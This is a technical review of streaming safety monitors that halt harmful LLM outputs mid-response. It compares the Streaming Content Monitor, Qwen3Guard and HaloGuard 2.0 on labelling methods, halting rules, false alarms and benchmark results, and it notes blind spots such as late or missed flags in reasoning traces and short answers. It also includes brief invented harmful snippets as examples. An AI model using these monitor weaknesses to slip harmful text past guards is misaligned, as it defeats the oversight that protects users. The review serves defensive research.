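For example, a model might respond, "Trespassing is illegal. Wait until dark, cut the padlock, then hide the tools." The second sentence is harmful, so FineHarm's method would label its verbs and nouns as harmful. The scores below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

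| Word | Label | Score | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespassing | safe | 0.74 | 1 |
| is | safe | 0.05 | 1 |
| illegal | safe | 0.31 | 1 |
| Wait | harmful | 0.48 | 1 |
| until | safe | 0.12 | 1 |
| dark | harmful | 0.76 | 2 |
| cut | harmful | 0.88 | 3 |
| the | safe | 0.09 | 3 |
| padlock | harmful | 0.93 | 4: halt |

With k = 1, the monitor would have halted at the first word, before any harm. With k = 4, it halts at "padlock", before the user learns what to do with the tools. The user still sees five words, or six if the operator sends each word before the monitor has scored it.

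In tests by Li and colleagues, raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

But the count never goes down, so the mistake on "Trespassing" still counts for the rest of the response. If one safe token in 1,000 scores above the threshold and errors are independent, the chance of at least four errors is about 2% in a 1,000-token response and 57% in a 4,000-token one. Safe responses in FineHarm average only 216 words, so k = 4 may be too low for much longer ones. Counting only flagged tokens among the last 50, for example, would prevent old mistakes from adding up.

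### What an average of 18% hides

Li and colleagues report that the monitor reaches a macro F1 above 0.95 after seeing only the first 18% of a response on average. The 18% average covers only harmful responses that the monitor halted. The monitor has to read all of a safe response before passing it, and safe responses account for half of the macro F1.

The halting point also varies widely around the 18% average. The monitor halted about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and just over 80% within the first 30%. If halts fall in the middle of those ranges on average, the remaining fifth must average about 48% of the way through. The average harmful response in FineHarm has 416 words, so these later halts would typically come after about 200 words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the monitor halts only at the end.

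Like SentGuard's Det@2, the 18% is measured from the start of the response, not from the onset of harm. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the monitor's halts with the first explicitly harmful token, which people had marked in 300 responses. The 7-billion-parameter monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard both tended to halt well before that token. Fang and colleagues were promoting a competing guard, and the result may not hold for subtler cases because they chose responses in which the harm was easy to locate. It still suggests that some of the monitor's speed comes from premature halts.

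Access to the prompt could explain how the monitor halts so early. In FineHarm, 68% of responses to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with 1.6% of responses to harmless ones. A rule that ignored the response and flagged every harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of harmful responses and reach a macro F1 of 0.78, but it would also flag 37.5% of safe responses. The monitor flags only 2.3% of them, so it must be using the response too. But many safe responses to harmful prompts are presumably refusals, which are recognizable from their first few words. The monitor could therefore be flagging any response that starts to comply with a harmful prompt, as SentGuard may do.

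Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the monitor responds to the text itself. It halts mostly on verbs and nouns, which they interpret as attention to harmful actions and their objects. This evidence is weak, because the training labels never mark prepositions or conjunctions as harmful. In a more interesting example, a response condemns poaching, then continues "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity". The monitor reacted to "However", which comes just before the instructions.

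### The score falls outside FineHarm

Li and colleagues tested the monitor's accuracy only on a held-out tenth of FineHarm. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on eight sets of responses while evaluating their own guard in *PGuard*. It scored an F1 of 0.973 on FineHarm, close to the 0.972 that Li and colleagues report for harmful responses, but averaged 0.782 over all eight sets and 0.754 without FineHarm. Its lowest score was 0.590, on XSTest's answers to alarming-sounding prompts.

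| Guard | F1 on FineHarm | Average F1 on the other seven | F1 on XSTest | Safe XSTest responses flagged | WildChat responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 0.973 | 0.754 | 0.590 | 6.33% | 9.06% |
| WildGuard | 0.991 | 0.791 | 0.912 | 0.38% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.960 | 0.811 | 0.890 | 0.76% | 1.94% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.972 | 0.851 | 0.827 | 1.81% | 3.94% |

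(The averages without FineHarm follow from the individual scores in *PGuard*.)

Overfitting to its own data seems to explain only part of the monitor's drop outside FineHarm, because the other three guards also did very well on FineHarm and much worse elsewhere. WildGuard, which was released with the dataset that supplied most of FineHarm's responses, even outscored the monitor there. FineHarm seems to be an easy test, which would make sense if the filter removed the borderline answers. F1 scores on FineHarm are also higher because 44% of its responses are harmful.

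The monitor's false alarms are harder to explain away. It flagged about 9% of responses in WildChat, which *PGuard* treats as harmless everyday traffic, more than four times as many as Qwen3Guard-Stream. On XSTest, its seemingly tolerable false positive rate of 6.33% is consistent with its F1 of only 0.590 if few responses are harmful. For example, if 5% were harmful and the monitor caught 95% of them, that rate would give an F1 of about 0.60.

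These mistakes are to be expected from a guard that saw few safe answers with sensitive sentences in training. Fang and colleagues blame token labels in general, which they argue teach a guard to react to isolated keywords. But Qwen3Guard-Stream also learned from token labels and raised far fewer false alarms, so the cause is more likely the way FineHarm was labelled and filtered. *Kelp* identifies another problem, which is that FineHarm's responses come from older models rather than the model that the guard will protect. Retraining the monitor with the discarded safe responses would show how much the filter matters.

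The comparison isn't entirely fair to the monitor. Lin, Wu and colleagues calibrated their own guard's thresholds on separate data but used the others' default settings where these existed. A higher k might have removed many of the monitor's false alarms.

Scores from different outside tests should also be compared with care. Fang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.598 for the monitor on SafeRLHF, a set of responses with safety labels, while *PGuard* reports 0.901 on a set with the same name. Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores differ by almost as much between the two tests, so the teams probably used different samples or labels. On the other two response sets that both teams used, the monitor's scores differ by less than four points. Its average in the test by Fang and colleagues was 0.745, about the same as that of the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard.

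### Using the monitor to label training data

Li and colleagues also used the monitor to help train a model to behave more safely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In their version, the monitor scores each token of the rejected response, and training penalises the highest-scoring tokens most.

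Li and colleagues tried DPO with and without token scores on a Llama model that had no safety training, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning less harm. Adding token scores raised the rating for emotional harm from 2.6 to 7.2 and for insults from 6.5 to 7.6. For physical harm, it lowered the rating from 5.7 to 3.9, the same as before either kind of training. Answers about crime stayed near the bottom of the scale with either method, and average helpfulness fell from 5.61 to 5.42 with token scores. They describe this work as preliminary.

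## Qwen3Guard in its streaming and finished-output versions

Li and colleagues compared their monitor with finished-output classifiers only on FineHarm, which seems to be an easy test. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, allows a broader comparison. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a finished-output version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, and a streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The team built both versions from related data and tested them on the same benchmarks.

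### A written verdict, or a label for every token

Qwen3Guard-Gen is a chat model fine-tuned for moderation. It reads a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation. It then outputs a safety level, any harm categories that apply and, for responses, whether the response is a refusal. Its training data contains about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used models without it to produce harmful examples.

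In its announcement, Qwen recommends the finished-output version for labelling datasets and for supplying rewards when training another model. Zhao and colleagues used it to supply rewards for training a small Qwen model. When they rewarded only answers that the guard labelled safe, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When they also penalised refusals and rewarded helpfulness, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and WildGuard classified 98.1% of answers as safe, up from 64.7% before training. The second reward relied on the guard's refusal label, which the streaming version doesn't produce.

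Qwen3Guard-Stream writes nothing. It is a Qwen3 language model with two classification heads, which are small layers that turn the hidden state at a token into probabilities. The prompt head gives one verdict, at the token that ends the user's message. The response head gives a verdict after every token of the answer. If h is the hidden state at a token, the response head computes

x = LayerNorm(V · h), then y = softmax(W · x).

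V and W are learned weights, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. Softmax turns the result into one probability for each safety level. Another set of weights gives the probabilities for the harm categories in the same way. The hidden states come from the guard's own Qwen3 model, so this is an external guard.

To train the response head, the team averaged the cross-entropy loss over all the tokens in each response. Unlike Anthropic's first output classifier, which learned from one label per response, Qwen3Guard-Stream learns from labels that change from safe to unsafe partway through a response. The team therefore had to find the token where each harmful response becomes harmful.

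### Finding the first unsafe token

Annotators often disagree about the exact token, so Zhao and colleagues automated the search. They start with a response already labelled unsafe or controversial (a middle level for disputed cases) and test its prefixes as follows:

1. Several language models continue the prefix to the end of a response.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen labels each completed response. The prefix passes if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
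3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads only the prefix and judges whether it is already unsafe. Its instructions forbid it to guess what comes next.
4. The first token whose prefix passes both tests is the onset. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a colleague's email account, and the team samples 20 continuations of each prefix. The response and counts below are invented.

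| Newest words in the prefix | Harmful continuations | Judge's verdict | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Email accounts hold private information." | 9 of 20 | safe | safe |
| "To get into hers, start by" | 18 of 20 | safe | safe |
| "sending a fake login page" | 20 of 20 | unsafe | unsafe (onset) |
| "that looks like" | not needed | not needed | unsafe |

The 85% test is a forecast that estimates what share of the likely endings would be harmful. On its own, it would put the onset at "start by", before the response gives any instructions. Zhao and colleagues added the judge because language models can easily continue harmless text in a harmful way, which makes the forecast exaggerate the risk.

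Since a prefix has to pass both tests, the forecast can only move the onset later than the judge alone would put it. If a response quotes a threat, the judge might flag it at once. But if most continuations explain why the threat is illegal, the prefix fails the 85% test and its label stays safe. The onset label therefore marks text that is already harmful and that the rest of the response is unlikely to make safe. Kavumba and colleagues later trained StreamGuard on such forecasts directly, which raised the average F1 at 8 billion parameters from 80.4 to 81.9.

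Sampling makes the labels somewhat noisy. If 80% of all possible continuations of a prefix are harmful, a sample of 20 will still reach the 85% mark about 41% of the time. The earliest prefix that passes sets the label for the rest of the response, and each token gives another chance to pass by luck, so the labeled onset can be too early. Requiring the judge to also label the prefix unsafe reduces this error.

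The method also requires a lot of computation. With ten continuations per prefix, a 400-token response would need 4,000 continuations and 4,000 verdicts from Qwen3Guard-Gen. *Kelp* points to this extra annotation work and reports that its own guard, trained only on whole-response labels, had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream in most tests on public datasets. That result comes from a competitor, and F1 does not measure the timing of detection, which onset labels should improve most.

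### Controversial text and the two-flag rule

Both versions classify text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Text is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if different operators could reasonably disagree about it. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

To find controversial examples, the team split its training data into two halves. On each half, it trained one classifier that tended to say "safe" and another that tended to say "unsafe", by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Both classifiers then labelled the other half, and any example on which they disagreed became controversial. (The technical report says that the stricter classifier got extra safe examples, but also that extra safe examples make a classifier more permissive, so it has probably swapped the two descriptions.)

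Qwen3Guard's scores can depend more on the mode, strict or loose, than on the version. On the prompts in Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen has an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The two modes' scores are generally closer on responses than on prompts.

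In tests of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a response counted as flagged only when the model flagged two tokens in a row. Suppose the model wrongly flags one safe token in 1,000 and these errors are independent. Halting at a single flag would then cut off 63% of safe 1,000-token responses, while the two-flag rule would cut off about 0.1%. Real errors cluster, so the rule helps less than that. If half of all false flags are followed by another on the next token, the rule prevents only about half of the false alarms. The rule also delays a correct halt by one token, or 0.02 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

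Under the two-flag rule, mistaken flags far apart in a long response don't add up to a halt, as they can with the running count in Li and colleagues' monitor. The rule suits Qwen's labels, which mark every token after the onset as unsafe, including words such as "the". FineHarm labels such words safe, so a guard trained on it would produce fewer unbroken runs of flags.

### What streaming costs in accuracy

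The table gives average F1 scores on responses.

| Responses | Version | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Finished output | 81.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| English | Streaming | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| Chinese | Finished output | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Chinese | Streaming | 81.9 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 17 languages | Finished output | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| 17 languages | Streaming | 70.6 | 75.5 | 75.8 |

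(The English averages cover six test sets in strict mode. The others use whichever mode scored better on each test set or language.)

The streaming version scores about 2.5 to 3 points lower than the finished-output version in English and 1.8 to 3.6 points lower in other languages. The English gap is 1.9 to 2.8 points in Zhao and colleagues' own averages, which also include a set of reasoning traces (the working that some models write before an answer) and use the better mode for each test set.

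In English, the smallest finished-output version scores 81.3, slightly more than the largest streaming version, which has about 13 times as many parameters. An operator who can wait for a response to finish may therefore get equally good verdicts from a much smaller model.

*PGuard* reports a later test of the two largest versions, both in strict mode, on eight sets of responses:

| Test set | Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
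|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 0.785 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3Guard's own test set | 0.924 | 0.803 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.781 | 0.746 |
| BeaverTails | 0.865 | 0.851 |
| FineHarm | 0.972 | 0.960 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.909 | 0.930 |
| XSTest | 0.827 | 0.890 |
| Average | 0.866 | 0.830 |

The average gap of 3.6 points is close to Qwen's own result, but nearly all of it comes from the first two rows. On the other six sets, the averages are 0.870 and 0.867. The streaming version scores higher on XSTest and SafeRLHF, although it scored more than four points lower on both in Qwen's own tests. The teams probably used different samples or labels, so a ranking on any single test set is weak evidence of which version is better.

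The streaming version raises fewer false alarms than the finished-output version, even though it could raise one at hundreds of points in each response. Besides the results on XSTest and WildChat, *PGuard* reports that the streaming version flagged 0.13% of safe responses from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, compared with 1.44% for the finished-output version. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the rates were 0.12% and 0.46%. If these rates are typical, the streaming version's average F1 is lower mainly because it misses harmful responses. The classifiers that Li and colleagues ran on unfinished text had the opposite problem of flagging too many safe responses. Qwen's onset labels and two-flag rule both make flags rarer, which may explain the difference.

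The absolute rates are less certain, because Kavumba and colleagues found that the same streaming version flagged 4.6% of safe XSTest responses, about six times the rate reported in *PGuard*.

### The versions differ in more than timing

The two versions share a family of base models but produce their verdicts differently. Qwen3Guard-Gen receives the safety policy in its input and writes its verdict as text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream must learn the policy from labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers were also more accurate when they predicted the verdict as a word.

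In training, the finished-output version learns from one label per response, while the streaming version learns from token labels that depend partly on the finished-output version's classifications. The streaming version can therefore learn the other version's mistakes, as well as new ones where the labels mark the wrong token as the start of harmful content.

The results on prompts help separate these causes, because both versions read the whole prompt before judging it. In strict mode, the streaming version's average F1 on English prompts is level with the finished-output version's at the smallest size and slightly higher at the other two. This suggests that the classification head reduces accuracy only slightly, and that the loss on responses comes mostly from judging partial text or from the token labels. But if each version uses its better mode on each test set, the finished-output version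 leads on prompts by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and the further loss on responses is only 1.0 to 1.7 points.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the streaming version's partial context and strict time limits. Those constraints cannot explain the smallest streaming model's results on multilingual prompts. It scored 64.4 and its finished-output counterpart scored 74.8, although both had the complete prompt. A small model may need the written instructions more in languages it knows less well.

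Zhao and colleagues do not report how Qwen3Guard-Stream scores when only its label at the last token of each response counts. Comparing that score with its usual one would isolate the effect of deciding early.

### How soon the flag comes

To measure delay, the team asked annotators to mark the first sentence in which a response becomes unsafe or controversial, and dropped responses on which the annotators disagreed. That left 813 direct answers and 569 responses with a reasoning trace.

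In the direct answers, the streaming version's first flag fell within the marked sentence about 86% of the time. In an outside test on the same 813 answers, Kavumba and colleagues counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of that sentence:

| Parameters | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 4 billion | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

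Late flags are rare, so when the guard catches a harmful answer, it usually does so quickly. But this is weak evidence that it can find where the harm begins, because the marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of the examples, as Kavumba and colleagues note. A rule that flagged every response at its second token would therefore land in the marked sentence about 91% of the time, more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream does. The test contains no safe responses, so halting those too would not lower the rule's score.

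Comparing the two sets of figures also suggests that the guard may halt some answers too early. In the outside test, it had flagged between 88% and 91% of all the answers by the end of the marked sentence. In Qwen's own test, the first flag fell inside that sentence in only about 86% of answers. If the two tests are comparable, the guard would have flagged the other 2 to 5% before the sentence began. Only 9% of the answers have an earlier sentence in which this could happen, so it would have flagged roughly a quarter to a half of those too early. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that the guard tends to halt before the first explicitly harmful token.

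Unsafe content is harder to detect in reasoning traces, which Zhao and colleagues describe as informal and loosely structured. A model may discuss a dangerous method in a trace before deciding whether to reveal it. The guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these responses, and in the rest it flagged the content later or not at all. The technical report presents the 128 tokens as a delay, so the count presumably starts at the marked sentence, though the wording could also mean the first 128 tokens of the response. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about 2.6 seconds.

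How much a late flag matters depends on whether users can see the reasoning trace. If the operator hides it, a flag that arrives 300 tokens late may still come before the answer begins, in which case the user sees no harmful text. But a user who can watch the trace as it streams could see several paragraphs of harmful text before the flag arrives.

### Running costs and Qwen's tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions' computing time as responses grew longer. They ran Qwen3Guard-Gen again on the whole response after every 32 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processed each new token once. Qwen3Guard-Stream's time grew almost in proportion to response length, and Qwen3Guard-Gen's grew much faster. For a 600-token response, Qwen3Guard-Gen would run 19 times and read 6,072 response tokens, about ten times as many as Qwen3Guard-Stream.

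This shows why a finished-output guard is a poor substitute for a streaming one, but an operator would normally run Qwen3Guard-Gen only once, at the end. It would then process the same 600 tokens together and generate a few short lines. Zhao and colleagues do not compare the streaming version with that single check, and they report only relative times.

The streaming version also adds a second language model to the service. If an operator uses the 8-billion-parameter version to guard a model of the same size, computation per response token roughly doubles. *PGuard* reports that serving a second large guard can raise total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model.

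The streaming version takes token numbers from Qwen3's vocabulary as input, while Qwen3Guard-Gen can take ordinary text. In the model card for the largest streaming version, Qwen therefore recommends using it mainly with models that share this vocabulary. For any other model, the operator has to convert the text into Qwen's tokens as it arrives.

Converting a stream is awkward because vocabularies split words differently. Suppose the model sends "synth" and then "esis", but Qwen's vocabulary has a single token for "synthesis". If the operator passes on "synth" immediately, the guard stores results for a token that would not normally appear there, and later verdicts build on those results. Waiting for the rest of the word delays the guard slightly. Some tokens contain only part of a character, such as an emoji, and can't be converted until the rest arrives. Kavumba and colleagues had to skip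 such points when they compared guards with different vocabularies. They also note that onset labels are tied to one vocabulary, which makes them harder to reuse for training other guards.

Qwen's example for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, needs a special version of that program and sends the response to the guard eight tokens at a time. The first token of each group therefore waits about 0.14 seconds for the other seven before the guard sees it. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard stream*, the classification heads come as separate code that doesn't work with version 5 of Transformers, a widely used library for running models.

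### Rewriting instead of halting

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream in CARE, a framework by Hu and colleagues that lets the model revise a flagged response instead of ending it. CARE keeps the latest text in a buffer. In this test, the buffer held 40 tokens. When the guard flags something, the system goes back to an earlier point, has the model reflect on the problem and lets it try again, up to five times.

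On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, rewriting raised the share of answers that a Qwen judge rated safe from 47.5% to 85.7%. It made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. With reasoning switched on, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the average wait was 101 tokens. Ordinary users would trigger far fewer rewrites, but a 40-token buffer would still delay their first text by 0.8 seconds.

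CARE normally uses a guard that writes its verdicts, like Qwen3Guard-Gen. Zhao and colleagues replaced it to save computation and time, but they don't report how safe the answers were with the original guard. The streaming version has lower recall, and a harmful passage it misses never triggers a rewrite, which could offset some of the benefit of checking every token.

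## HaloGuard 2.0 and guards that judge the prompt instead of the response

The Streaming Content Monitor, SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream can all read the user's prompt, and they may all halt some responses before any harm appears. A guard that bases its verdict on the prompt can halt a response without waiting for its content. Lenin and colleagues found this flaw in the first version of their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, and measured it before trying to correct it.

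HaloGuard 2.0 is an external guard with 0.8 billion parameters, built on a small Qwen model. It reads a short safety policy, the prompt and the response so far, and a linear layer turns the hidden state at each response token into a probability of harm. Its developers designed it to run behind HaloGuard 1.0, which screens prompts. An output guard that only repeats a verdict on the prompt adds little there, because the harmful responses it needs to catch come from prompts that HaloGuard 1.0 let through.

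### One prompt with two answers

The same prompt can lead to a safe answer or a harmful one. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and offers to help if the user is locked out of their own network, while another begins to list steps for breaking in.

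Lenin and colleagues tested their guard on 332 matched pairs of this kind, but made the two answers harder to tell apart. They are similar in vocabulary and length, and the unsafe one turns harmful only partway through. The table illustrates such a pair with invented answers to the Wi-Fi question.

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | explains how Wi-Fi passwords work | explains how Wi-Fi passwords work |
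| Continuation | suggests asking the neighbour for a guest login | gives steps for breaking in |
| A guard that judges only the prompt | halts in the opening | halts in the opening |
| A guard that judges the response | lets the answer finish | halts once the steps begin |

A pair counts as correct only if the guard halts the unsafe answer and leaves its twin alone. A guard that judges only the prompt gets no pairs right, even if it halts every unsafe answer. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did only slightly better:

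| Answers the guard halted | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0 | 0% |

(The counts follow from the reported shares.)

It therefore halted 59.6% of the unsafe answers and 45.8% of the safe ones. On the unsafe answers, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The split of 46 to 0 in the last rows means that the guard made some use of the response, because a guard that used only the prompt, with some random error, would have got about as many pairs backwards as right. Lenin and colleagues instead see the zero as a sign that the guard was deciding from the prompt, since a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. That inference is weak, because a perfect guard never would. The 152 pairs in which HaloGuard 2.0 halted both answers, and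 the alarms that came before the harm, are better evidence that it relied mainly on the prompt.

The same pattern appeared in the benchmark errors of a later, intermediate version, where 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, safe responses that it went on to flag scored 0.59, compared with 0.24 for other safe responses. One token reveals very little about an answer, so most of that gap must come from the prompt.

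### How the training data rewarded the shortcut

The first training set contained 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were unsafe. In 97.8% of the unsafe ones, the harm began at the first token. Only about 3,200 started safely and then turned harmful.

When a response is harmful from its first token, the correct label is the same at every position, so the guard can pick a label at the start and never change it. If prompts in the training set also tend to predict the labels, as they do in FineHarm, the guard can pick the label before the response begins.

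This shortcut adds little to the training loss. Suppose a guard recognises harmful prompts and gives a score of 0.95 to every token of the 300-token responses that follow. If the whole response is harmful, the average loss per token is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the first 100 tokens are safe, each of those has a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and the average for the response rises to 1.03. But when only 2.2% of unsafe responses have a safe opening, the average over all unsafe responses is about 0.07, so training does little to make the guard wait for harmful text.

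An operator could keep the guard from judging the prompt instead of the response by hiding the prompt, as Anthropic did with its first output classifier, but the guard would then miss harm that depends on the prompt. Training therefore has to teach the guard to judge the response with the prompt as context.

### Why early detection on ordinary benchmarks can mislead

A benchmark of responses that are harmful from the start has the same weakness as the training set. A guard that decides from the prompt will halt such a response after a token or two, which looks like very fast detection. It would score well on measures that count from the start of the response, such as SentGuard's Det@2 or the Streaming Content Monitor's average of 18%. Fang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring from a harmful token that people had marked.

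The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes SingStreamBench, a benchmark designed to expose the problem. Its 210 manually checked examples include safe refusals of harmful requests, safe openings that continue safely, and harmful answers that begin with harmless background. The main measure is token-level AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and the largest SingProbe guard both score 0.955 on FineHarm, but on SingStreamBench the SingProbe guard scores 0.960 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 0.868.

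The two guards look identical on the older test but quite different on the newer one. SingProbe's developers built their guard and the benchmark, and their training data also pairs harmful prompts with safe and harmful responses, so SingProbe's lead is unsurprising. The benchmark also adds long background passages and multi-part questions, which could lower Qwen3Guard-Stream's score for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. No one has published Qwen3Guard-Stream's accuracy on matched pairs like those of Lenin and colleagues.

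Data from Mishra and colleagues shows how many safe responses a guard could block by judging the prompt instead of the response. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models, used a language model to label the 41,944 resulting exchanges, and checked a sample of the labels against two human annotators. The prompts' sources had labelled about 53% of them malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Only 18 prompts got a harmful response from all seven models. A guard that halted every response to a prompt labelled malicious would have stopped about half of the safe responses. That share would be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer prompts are malicious. Many of the prompts labelled malicious are also prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions but don't necessarily request harmful content.

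Mishra and colleagues also trained five classifiers on prompts with complete responses, then tested them on growing portions of each response, starting with none of it. Four of the five had an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 from the prompt alone, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 with the full response, so much of their early performance comes from the prompt. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard, was close to useless without a response. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.05 with no response, 0.78 after 30% of it and 0.885 at the end. Its early performance must come from the response, though it may only be recognising an opening such as "Sure! Here is how". Other studies of early detection could easily add the same no-response test as a control.

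### Training on safe and unsafe twins

To correct the flaw, Lenin and colleagues created another 106,043 responses, about half of them unsafe. They sorted the first version's mistakes into types and had language models write new examples of each. The types included false alarms caused by the prompt, innocent uses of alarming words, and answers that refuse at first and then comply.

Every safe response in this set has a matching unsafe response, so neither the topic nor the prompt predicts the label. In an earlier attempt, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe responses to match. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

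The same language model has to write both twins, or the guard can learn to recognise the writer. In an early version of the set, a different model wrote each twin. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think differences in writing style explain part of this mismatch. The benchmarks may also contain few responses that turn harmful partway, so a real improvement on such responses would barely change the scores.

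About half of the new unsafe responses open with safe text, such as a caveat, a general overview or a refusal. If the guard from the earlier calculation kept scoring every token at 0.95, its average loss on unsafe responses would rise from 0.07 to about 0.55.

The developers generate the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, then join them, so they know exactly where the continuation starts. For the first training set, a language model quoted the first harmful passage and a program searched the response for that quotation. Qwen's method needs many sampled continuations for each prefix. Joining two pieces is simpler than either method, but the label marks only where they join, and the continuation may begin with a few harmless words. The guard might also learn to notice an abrupt change of style.

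In the second phase, training also gives each token within 16 positions of the onset three times the weight of the others. In a 600-token response that turns harmful at token 100, those 33 tokens carry about 15% of the total weight, compared with 5.5% if every token counted equally. This increases the penalty for changing the verdict at the wrong moment. The first phase used a factor of five, but only for the 2.2% of unsafe responses that had a safe opening.

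### Averaging the two models gives back some of the correction

Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the first version on the new responses alone. In an early round of this work, this corrective model scored an average F1 of 69.1 on the benchmarks, below the original's 72.8. It relied less on the prompt, but its scores for safe and harmful responses were closer together, so no single threshold separated them as well. A new model trained on both datasets at once scored 70.7.

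They got a better result by averaging the two models' weights:

θ_released = ½ · θ_base + ½ · θ_corrective.

The released guard averages the weights of the original and corrective models, so a weight that is 0.40 in the original and 0.52 in the corrective model becomes 0.46. The operator then runs only one model, whereas averaging the two models' scores would require running both. Averaging the weights can work because the corrective model began as a copy of the original, so their weights are still fairly similar.

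Averaging improves the benchmark score but weakens the ability that the new data was meant to teach. Onset recall measures how well the guard catches harm that begins partway through a response. In another early round, the equal average had an F1 of 81.0 and an onset recall of 47.6%, while the corrective model alone had an F1 of 76.3 and an onset recall of 72.6%. Lenin and colleagues released the equal average but acknowledge that an operator who cares most about early halts may prefer a model closer to the corrective one.

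HaloGuard 2.0 doesn't report the released guard's matched-pair accuracy, which would be the main test of whether the correction worked. The 88% can't be used instead because it comes from the early training set with the different writers. The low onset recall comes from a round between the first version and the release, but it suggests that the released guard may still miss much of the harm that starts late.

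### A stopping rule with two ways to trigger

The released guard halts a response at the first token t for which

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70.

The first condition lets the guard act on a single token if its score is high enough. The second ignores an isolated moderate spike, as Qwen's two-flag rule does. HaloGuard's multilingual version cannot act on a single token and needs three scores in a row of at least 0.675. The table applies both rules to invented scores.

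| Scores for each token | HaloGuard 2.0 | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.81, 0.35, 0.15 | no halt | no halt |
| 0.20, 0.74, 0.78, 0.90 | halts at token 3 | halts at token 4 |
| 0.98 (a one-token answer) | halts at token 1 | cannot halt |

A rule that requires a run of k high scores can never flag a response shorter than k tokens. If someone asks which of two chemicals to buy for a weapon, a one-word answer may be all they need. The rule also misses harm confined to the last few tokens of a long response. Short answers are a good reason to keep the single-score condition, but it only helps if the operator holds back each token until the guard has checked it. Otherwise, the user receives the one-word answer before the guard halts the response.

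### Fewer false alarms, but no fewer misses on WildGuardTest

The correction raised the average F1 on the six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and reduced false positives from 1,465 to 912. The results for each benchmark are less even:

| Benchmark | Safe responses flagged, before and after | Harmful responses missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% → 0.0% | 15.5% → 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% → 17.7% | 31.2% → 21.1% |
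| BeaverTails | 26.0% → 18.3% | 32.5% → 19.4% |
| XSTest | 14.1% → 5.4% | 14.1% → 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% → 27.0% | 23.9% → 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% → 4.9% | 28.7% → 30.1% |

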